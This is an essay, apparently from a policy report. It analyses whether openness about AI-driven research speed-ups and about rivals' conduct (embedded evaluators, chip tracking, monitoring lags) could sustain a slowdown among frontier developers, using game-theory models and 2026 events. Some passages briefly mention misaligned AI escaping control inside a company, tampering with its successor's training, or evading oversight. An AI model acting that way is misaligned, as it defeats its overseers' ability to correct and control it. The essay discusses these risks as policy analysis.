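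No single measure shows what share of research AI does. Computing's share of a company's research spending is easy to calculate (80% if $8 billion of a $10 billion budget goes to computing), but a rise could mean that AI is replacing researchers, that training runs are bigger, or that chips are more expensive. Chan and colleagues would combine this figure with other signs, such as how many researchers the company employs and how they spend their time. If researchers spend less time writing code and more time checking what AI has written, AI is probably doing more of the work.

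The speed-up is harder to measure, increasingly so as AI improves. In METR's later trial, 30% to 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed the tasks where AI probably helped most, so its estimate was likely too low.

Even accurate figures may arrive too late, because most of the measures record automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues also point out that AI could take over nearly all research while people still limit the pace of research, for example by choosing its direction. Automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically but would hardly change the figures. Companies might also understate automation because they fear government intervention, so outsiders would need to check the numbers or collect them.

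Developers would also need a common measure of progress. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's "High" threshold, as Chan and colleagues quote it, is a model as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. If each company announced that it had crossed its own threshold, its competitors still would not know which company was progressing faster.

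In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should disclose the capabilities of the models they use internally, often to automate research. They also want developers to disclose how staff use these models, what safeguards apply and who is responsible. The gap between internal and released models can be substantial. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Six weeks is also the minimum training delay Anthropic announced in November, so a hidden lead of this size could cancel out a rival's entire slowdown.

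METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the broadest attempt to look inside several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. According to an automated summary of the report, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found none of them significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May. That is reassuring about May, but it does not show that the gap between internal and public models was small during METR's assessment two or three months earlier, because an internal model that was well ahead in March could have been publicly documented by May.

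### What do the rules require?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires each large frontier developer to publish a description of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. As enacted in 2025, the Act also requires these developers to send summaries of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default, but they don't have to publish the summaries. Maheshwari and colleagues name New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act as another law relevant to internal use.

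Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many frontier companies stopped publishing how much computing power they used in training. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of this, but developers record it in technical documentation that regulators can request, so competitors and the public do not normally see it.

The US federal government relies on a voluntary review that it has not published. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reported in August that developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests may be classified. The review appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

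Officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, so they will usually see a model after its developer has had weeks or months to use it for research. Nolan reports that the framework would limit employees' access during the review. That could briefly stop their research use of the model, but it would not reveal how much the model had already contributed.

None of these provisions requires a figure for how much AI is speeding up research. METR had asked the US government in March 2025 to measure how far leading developers had automated their research. The federal review tests what a finished model can do and does not measure this automation.

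### Who should see the figures?

Publishing everything would do the most to create common knowledge among companies, legislators and foreign governments. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who argue that careful regulation "is simply impossible" if the public and even many experts do not know what companies are building. Publication could also reach voters. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But full publication would show competitors exactly where they stand, and might teach them how to catch up.

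A published conclusion can be of little use without its evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on unpublished tests, monitoring and survey results, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A competitor would be even harder to convince because it has more reason than METR to be suspicious.

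Reporting only to governments protects commercial secrets and still lets officials act. A government that knows the figures could slow all the competing American companies without telling any of them who is ahead. This works less well between countries, because the Chinese government would learn nothing from a confidential report to Washington. American officials are also trying to stay ahead of China, so they might see the benefits of winning more clearly than the danger. Secrecy also makes the rules hard to trust. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, told Nolan's readers that oversight belonged in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

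Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect sensitive measures confidentially and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. Aggregate figures could inform the public while hiding which company leads, but they conceal little from the companies themselves when there are only a few. Suppose four developers report speed-ups that average 1.6. One that knows its own figure is 1.9 can work out that the others average 1.5, and that it is probably ahead. If there were only two developers, each could calculate the other's figure exactly. A regulator could reveal less by announcing only that at least two developers had passed a given level, but a developer that had not passed it would still learn that it was behind and might take risks to catch up.

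METR came close to this arrangement when it wrote a private report for each of the four companies and then a public one about the industry as a whole. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's explanation that the companies could approve which non-public evidence it published. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. By contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its October assessment of a single company. The two reports covered different subjects, so grouping companies together may not explain the difference. The arrangement also depended on the companies' goodwill, since according to URIBurner any of them could have left at any point without the public finding out.

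A sensible compromise for now would be to publish detailed evidence of danger and the industry's overall pace of progress, but give company-level comparisons only to regulators. This would preserve much of the case for slowing while revealing less about who is ahead. Its main weakness is that foreign rivals would have to trust figures they could not check.

### Does shared evidence have to come first?

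The strongest argument for starting with openness about AI progress is that developers won't agree to slow down over a danger they doubt. In the worked example, a developer that puts the chance of self-acceleration below one in three would need evidence that the chance is higher before any assurance about rivals could persuade it to slow down.

When the developers in the worked example put that chance between 33% and 64%, small differences between their private estimates can prevent a joint slowdown. Public evidence that gave both the same estimate could remove this obstacle, even if each had already reached roughly the same conclusion by itself. Szkup and Trevino's laboratory subjects cooperated more when both had precise information, which also supports this argument.

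With more openness, a joint slowdown would be possible but not assured, because each developer would still do worse by slowing alone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. With few competitors, each firm expects to gain from building artificial general intelligence. Above a certain number, each expects building it to do more harm than good, but they all race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that stays out will suffer any catastrophe along with everyone else, so it might as well try to win. The model is about the number of firms rather than what they know, but it shows that agreement about the danger need not stop a race. Tan's *The Suicide Region* starts from the same puzzle among states, observing that the United States and China are investing faster in AI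 while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe.

Events in 2026 fit the reply better for the leading American companies, whose leaders already say the danger is serious but have not slowed together. Further data on how much AI speeds up research could matter more to the US government, because its president doubts the danger and it could bind those companies by law. A legislature convinced of the danger could act even if the companies don't trust each other. But governments are also the most likely to see winning the race as a military advantage, so evidence that AI evades its overseers would be more useful to them than evidence that AI is making research twice as fast.

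## Would more openness about rivals' plans and conduct help more?

Seeing what rivals are doing helps most when developers already think the danger is serious but each could still gain by racing in secret. It does not help developers that think the danger is small. Hearing what rivals plan to do helps less, because a company that intends to race has as much reason to promise restraint as one that intends to slow down.

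### Why promises are weaker evidence than conduct

In the worked example, a developer that continues always does better if its rival slows. It gets −6 instead of −10 if progress is self-accelerating, and 2 instead of 0 if it is not. A developer therefore wants its rival to believe that both will slow, whether or not it plans to slow itself.

Suppose a developer thinks its rival is 50% likely to slow. It expects a friendly statement from 95% of rivals that would slow and from 80% of those that would not. Hearing one raises its estimate only to 54%. Suppose instead that the rival delays a training run at a real loss to itself, which 60% of the willing rivals would do but only 10% of the others. The estimate rises to 86%, well above the 67% that the developer needs if it puts the chance of self-acceleration at one half. These percentages are invented, but in general an action is good evidence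 when an insincere company would lose too much by copying it.

OpenAI's treatment of outside evaluators shows how far a company's conduct can differ from its promises. On 12 September 2026 Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the earlier pledge. A rival that relied on the September pledge would have overestimated the access OpenAI would give evaluators.

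Promises can still matter when keeping them is in the speaker's interest. Barrett and Dannenberg's players kept their non-binding pledges far more often when breaking one would have hurt them. How much an AI developer would lose by breaking a promise depends partly on how quickly others would notice.

### How being seen changes the game

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two firms would keep to a joint slowdown without government enforcement. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is its total progress so far. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than racing, and disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. *Pacing* means advancing at the same speed as safety research.

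Each unit of capability a firm adds raises the logarithm of its own profit by α and lowers the logarithm of its rival's by β, where α is larger than β. The *hazard* is the rate at which disasters arrive, so a constant hazard of 0.9 means a 59% chance of disaster in one unit of time. The actual hazard may grow as capability gets further ahead of safety, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an *effective hazard*, the constant rate that would make racing just as harmful.

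| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½ | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get if they race together instead of pacing. If the hazard is below this cutoff, racing is worth the risk even when both firms do it. The upper cutoff is the extra growth that one firm gets by racing while its rival keeps pacing. If the hazard is between the cutoffs, racing is worth the risk for a firm that races alone, but not for two firms that race together.

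At a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9, two equal firms that start level with safety each get 0.400 by pacing together and 0.345 by racing together, relative to their starting profit. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 and neither firm ever reacts to the other. The model's profit formula then gives these payoffs:

| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The firm paces | 0.400 | 0.256 |
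| The firm races | 0.417 | 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since racing is better whatever the rival does. If each firm could immediately see the other speed up and would respond by racing too, a firm that broke away could expect 0.345 instead of 0.417. It would then do better to keep pacing, so monitoring would turn the game into a stag hunt.

Monitoring does not guarantee that the firms will pace, because racing also remains stable, even though both firms know exactly how large the danger is and would prefer to pace. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader has reached a capability of 0.20, level with safety, and its rival is at 0.10. If the leader paces until the rival catches up and both then race, it gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The leader should therefore slow down only if it expects the rival to stop racing once they are level.

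Here the leader needs to know the rival's plans, and inspecting the rival's present conduct can't reveal them, because the rival would be racing to catch up whatever it planned to do later. A public plan can help if monitoring has already made the plan worth following, since the two sides then only have to agree on which of two stable outcomes to expect.

The example also shows why the model is hard to apply to the United States and China. In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the leader waits for the follower to catch up. But Amodei wants American companies to slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. Chinese developers would have less reason to slow down under his plan than the follower has in the model, because pacing would leave them permanently behind.

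### How quickly must others notice?

Monitoring is rarely immediate, because a firm can hide its newest systems until it deploys them. Fudenberg and Koh derive a formula for the longest monitoring lag at which pacing is still stable. The next table applies this formula to the same parameters with a constant hazard. The paper does not report these figures itself.

| Hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing | Extra profit a cheat could build up by then |
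|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 84% |
| 1 or more | Any | – |

The time units are abstract, so a lag of 0.61 does not correspond to any number of months, and comparing the rows is more useful. When the known hazard rises by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, pacing can survive a lag about seven times as long. A firm that knows racing is very dangerous has less to gain from a head start, because a disaster may come before it can enjoy the profits.

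Below a hazard of 0.5, even instant monitoring cannot sustain pacing, because both firms would rather race. At a hazard of 1 or above, a pacing firm would not gain by racing even if its rival never found out. But in this version of the model, two firms that expect each other to race will race at any hazard, because a firm that slows alone cannot prevent a disaster that its rival is risking.

Faster safety research can replace some monitoring. If safety advanced at 80% of racing speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.6, firms would then keep to a pacing agreement without any monitoring, while at 50% they would need to detect cheating within 0.09 time units. Developers can share research on safeguards at little legal risk, so sharing it may be one of the easier ways to make a slowdown stable.

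In the model, each firm deters the other from cheating by threatening to race forever after any breach. An optimistic assumption in the model is that neither firm ever sees a breach that did not happen. Evidence about real AI companies is much less clear, as METR found at Anthropic. If rivals mistook a jump in test scores for cheating, the same threat could destroy an agreement that everyone was keeping. They would need a way to ask for an explanation before responding, which takes time.

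The model also assumes that hidden systems cause no harm until their developer deploys them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise before deployment, such as a misaligned AI escaping control inside the company or tampering with the training of its successor. If so, a long lag gives a cheat more time to build a lead and also exposes everyone to a danger that only one company can see.

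### When faster news makes things worse

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop for good but cannot slow down. In the model, the danger comes from advancing, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. The first to stop knows that its rival will notice and will then have no reason to continue.

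If news of a stop instead reaches the rival after a random delay, the firm that stopped keeps losing ground during the delay and still faces the danger its rival creates. In the example in *Racing to Ruin*, racing forever becomes a stable outcome if the average delay is longer than 15 time units. With shorter delays, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, although each would prefer the other to stop first.

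In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms therefore need to learn quickly that a rival has sped up, while in *Racing to Ruin* they need to learn quickly that a rival has stopped. A developer considering a slowdown would want both kinds of news, but a company has much more reason to publicise its restraint than its cheating.

Fudenberg and Koh then make firms unsure whether their rival is a type that never stops, whatever it sees. They call such rivals irrational, but in the AI race these might be developers that do not believe in the danger, or states that value winning above everything else. A firm always races if it thinks its rival is very likely to be of this type, but stopping first can be worthwhile if it is confident that the rival is rational. When firms' beliefs fall between these extremes, two rational firms may both stop on an agreed date, or both race forever.

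Faster monitoring can destroy an agreement of that kind. Each firm is tempted to ignore the agreed date and continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. Slow monitoring discourages this because the danger continues while a firm waits for proof. Faster monitoring makes waiting less dangerous, so both firms wait and neither stops. If monitoring becomes faster still, stopping first becomes attractive because a rational rival will soon follow.

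In the paper's example, this happens when firms see about an 8% chance that their rival is rational. The agreement fails once the average delay falls below about 2.3 time units, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only when it falls below about 0.6. With those parameters, the problem disappears if firms put the chance of a rational rival above about 12%. It may therefore hardly matter for AI companies, whose leaders surely trust each other more than that.

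But the result depends on patience. The example has a discount rate of 0.1, and two firms that stop together get more than eight times as much as two that race forever. If the discount rate is 1 and everything else stays the same, the formulas give the following results for firms that are 40% sure of a rational rival:

| Average delay | What rational firms can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Stop together on an agreed date, or race forever |
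| 0.5 | Only race forever |
| 0.25 | Stop first and expect a rational rival to follow, though both may still race |

The chance that two rational firms race forever can be as high as 69% at a delay of 0.25, but it cannot exceed about 20% as the delay approaches zero. Investors who want quick returns can therefore make partial improvements in monitoring more dangerous.

Unlike these firms, real developers can slow by a small amount, check whether their rivals have done the same, and then slow further if they have or resume if they have not. A developer that slows alone for six weeks loses much less than one that stops for good. Small steps also let each side judge the other by a series of actions instead of one promise about a distant date.

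### What can evaluators inside a company verify?

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Such evaluators shorten what *Cooperating against Catastrophe* calls the monitoring lag by examining a company's undeployed systems. Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example and conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress.

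Evaluators can reassure rivals only if the rivals trust them. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to use several organisations with different expertise, and to let evaluators report where they disagree with each other and with company staff. It also calls for each evaluator to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and pay that does not depend on its findings.

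In practice, Anthropic has gone furthest in opening itself to outside scrutiny. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that by 15 October the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR team members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic's research but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

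OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI with limited access, looking for signs that models try to undermine human control, including during training and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

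Rivals could learn from these two projects whether OpenAI is being careful, but neither project is meant to measure how fast OpenAI is improving its models. A company can pass every safety check and still be racing. METR's work at Anthropic did measure speed, so it is the best available test of whether evaluators could verify a slowdown.

The test could detect a large slowdown but might miss a smaller one. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration had a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic had promised to halve that pace, an evaluator with equally precise data would expect an estimate of about 0.95, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.4, and could just distinguish the halved pace from the full one. If Anthropic had promised to slow by a quarter, the interval would run from about 1.1 to 2.1 and overlap heavily with the original. These comparisons use a year of test scores, which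 is too long for any rival to wait to learn that it had slowed alone.

Evaluators can check particular decisions much faster. An evaluator with an employee's access could see whether Anthropic began pretraining its next model before January, or whether researchers used a new model during the 14-day wait. Developers who want rivals to believe them should promise things with a date or quantity, such as when a training run will start or how many chips it will use, because a promise to improve models more slowly is much harder to verify.

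A company can keep such specific promises and still speed up other work. For example, it could delay pretraining but move its chips and researchers to reinforcement learning. To rule this out, an evaluator would need to see how the company divides its whole computing budget, which is highly sensitive information.

Speed of reporting matters too. METR started work at Anthropic on 12 August and published on 5 November, 85 days later. That is quick for such a study but slow for detecting a breach. Permanent evaluators could report a breach within days if the company had agreed in advance that it could not delay or redact that report.

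METR is due to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could tell each company whether the other was keeping its promise without revealing how the other trains its models. According to Felstead's analysis, this would also be legally safer than a pact. But the companies would have to trust METR not to carry ideas between them, even by accident.

An evaluator can also correct a company's misleading claims. According to Brinsa, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report and suggested that describing the research speed-up as roughly twofold would have been more informative. Without an outsider who had read both versions, the public would not have known that they differed. This is good evidence that access matters, but Anthropic had chosen to show METR its private report. A company that wanted to cheat would try to keep evaluators away from the relevant project.

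The federal legislation that Amodei proposed in November would also require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits. Under a law, a company could not remove its evaluators when their findings became inconvenient. The legislation would cover American developers but would not give them information about what was happening in China.

### What can chips and data centres reveal?

Outsiders can look for the equipment that frontier AI needs without a developer's invitation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft agreement led by the United States and China. It is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, which goes far beyond the slowdowns that developers have proposed. But a slowdown agreed between countries would need many of the same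 checks.

The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Several existing models are slightly above the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the few factories that make them.

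Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy half the time, 16 of them would reach the lower limit in about two weeks and the upper limit in about four years. The owners of small hidden groups of chips could therefore break the rules on approval, but they would struggle to train a frontier model unless they found a way to combine the groups or to need far less computing power.

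The main gap is that better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed limit allows increasingly capable systems over time. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on such algorithms. That rule is much harder to check, because research can take place on small machines or in conversation. An agreement that only slows development could instead lower its limits each year, but governments would need to know how fast algorithms were improving to set them.

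Self-accelerating progress may also be hard to detect, because a developer can use existing models to do research, and this involves the same sort of computation as answering customers' questions. Inspectors who can tell training from ordinary use might still miss a thousand AI systems doing research. They would need to see what the models were working on, which requires the kind of access that embedded evaluators have.

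| Check | What it could confirm | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests just before release | What a finished model can do | Internal use, and models the developer never releases |
| Embedded evaluators | Training dates, use of AI in research, safeguards | Hidden projects, and developers that admit nobody |
| Tracking and inspecting chips | Large training runs, including undeclared ones | Better algorithms, and research that resembles ordinary use |
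| Whistleblowers and interviews | Deliberate concealment | Projects that very few people know about |

Combining checks is better than perfecting one, because each misses something different. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Suppose each layer has a 30% chance of catching a violation in any month. One layer would take an average of 3.3 months to catch it, while all six together would have an 88% chance each month and take an average of 1.1 months. The benefit is smaller if one trick can defeat several layers.

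Some of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined attacker, so governments cannot adopt the full system quickly. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could handle more of the verification. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together. Preparing would be worthwhile even for governments that do not want to slow AI development today, because they could not build a verification system in the few weeks after an emergency.

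### When reassurance exposes too much

Information that proves restraint can also help a rival. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. An inspector who can confirm how many missiles a country has may also learn where to strike them. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states keep arming even though an agreement would leave both better off. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in the arms competition between the two world wars, and in the Cold War.

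AI developers face a version of the same trade-off, which is why Anthropic redacted METR's report. METR could share its broad conclusions and say which depended on redacted evidence, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. The details most likely to convince a rival that Anthropic was telling the truth may also be the most useful to a rival trying to catch up.

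Openness also carries risks beyond commercial ones. A developer that shows how it trains models could speed up everyone's progress, which would defeat the purpose of a slowdown. Inspectors at a data centre might help someone steal a model or sabotage the site. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own proposal.

How much exposure a developer should accept depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is. In the worked example, suppose that letting inspectors in would raise the rival's chance of slowing from 30% to 90%, and that the developer would then slow too. If the developer puts the chance of self-acceleration at 40%, inspection gains it 1.9 points on average, so it should refuse inspection if it would lose more than that through leaks. At 80%, the gain is 5.7 points, so it should accept three times as much exposure. Evidence of the danger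 can therefore make slowing more attractive and verification politically possible.

Developers can also try to weaken the trade-off by revealing conclusions instead of evidence. An evaluator can report that a training run has not begun, or a monitoring device can report that a group of chips stayed within a limit, without describing the model. Anthropic says it uses evaluators because disclosing some of what it knows would help malicious actors or competitors. The rival must then trust the evaluator or device. Two American companies may both be willing to trust METR, but China and the United States would have little reason to trust each other's organisations, so each would want its own inspectors or equipment that both sides had examined.

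The trade-off is probably easiest to manage for simple facts. Telling a rival that a site has drawn little electricity for a month reveals almost nothing about how to build AI, whereas explaining why a new model is better reveals a great deal. Developers could therefore agree first on limits that can be verified with simple facts alone, even if those limits are a cruder way to slow progress.

### Which kind of openness helps when?

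The regimes in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* show how the two kinds of openness work together. The model assumes that both firms know the hazard, so the table extends it to firms that act on their best estimate.

| Danger as the developers see it | Openness about AI progress | Openness about rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Too low to justify pacing even together | Helps if the true danger is higher | Cannot sustain pacing |
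| High enough to pace together, but each could gain by cheating | Helps by making slower monitoring good enough | Makes it worth keeping an agreement |
| So high that cheating would not pay | Needed only to maintain that belief | Not needed to prevent cheating, though each must still expect the other to pace |

In the middle regime, either kind of openness might save an agreement. Suppose rivals take 0.3 time units to notice cheating and believe the hazard is 0.6. Pacing fails, because at that hazard they would have to notice cheating within 0.09 time units. They could fix this by cutting the lag by about 70%. Evidence that the hazard was about 0.77 would work equally well, without any change in monitoring. Which is easier depends on whether better measurements would show a greater danger. If they showed a hazard of 0.4, both firms would go back to racing, which would be the right choice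 by their own standards.

The main American developers are probably in the middle regime, if their leaders mean what they say about the danger. For them, faster and more specific checks on conduct would probably help more than another estimate of how much AI speeds up research. A government that thinks fears about AI are overblown is closer to the first regime, and inspecting its rivals would mainly help it learn how to stay ahead.

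Evaluators can reassure rivals about a developer only after it has begun to show restraint. When developers disagree about the danger, openness about conduct can even make a slowdown less likely, because a cautious developer that sees its rival racing loses any hope that the rival will slow down. Something like this may have happened in November 2026, when AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before. Amodei had called for a slower pace less than two months earlier. The figures mostly covered the time before his appeal, so they did not show that he had broken his word, but competitors could see that Anthropic had been accelerating, with no sign yet that it was slowing down.
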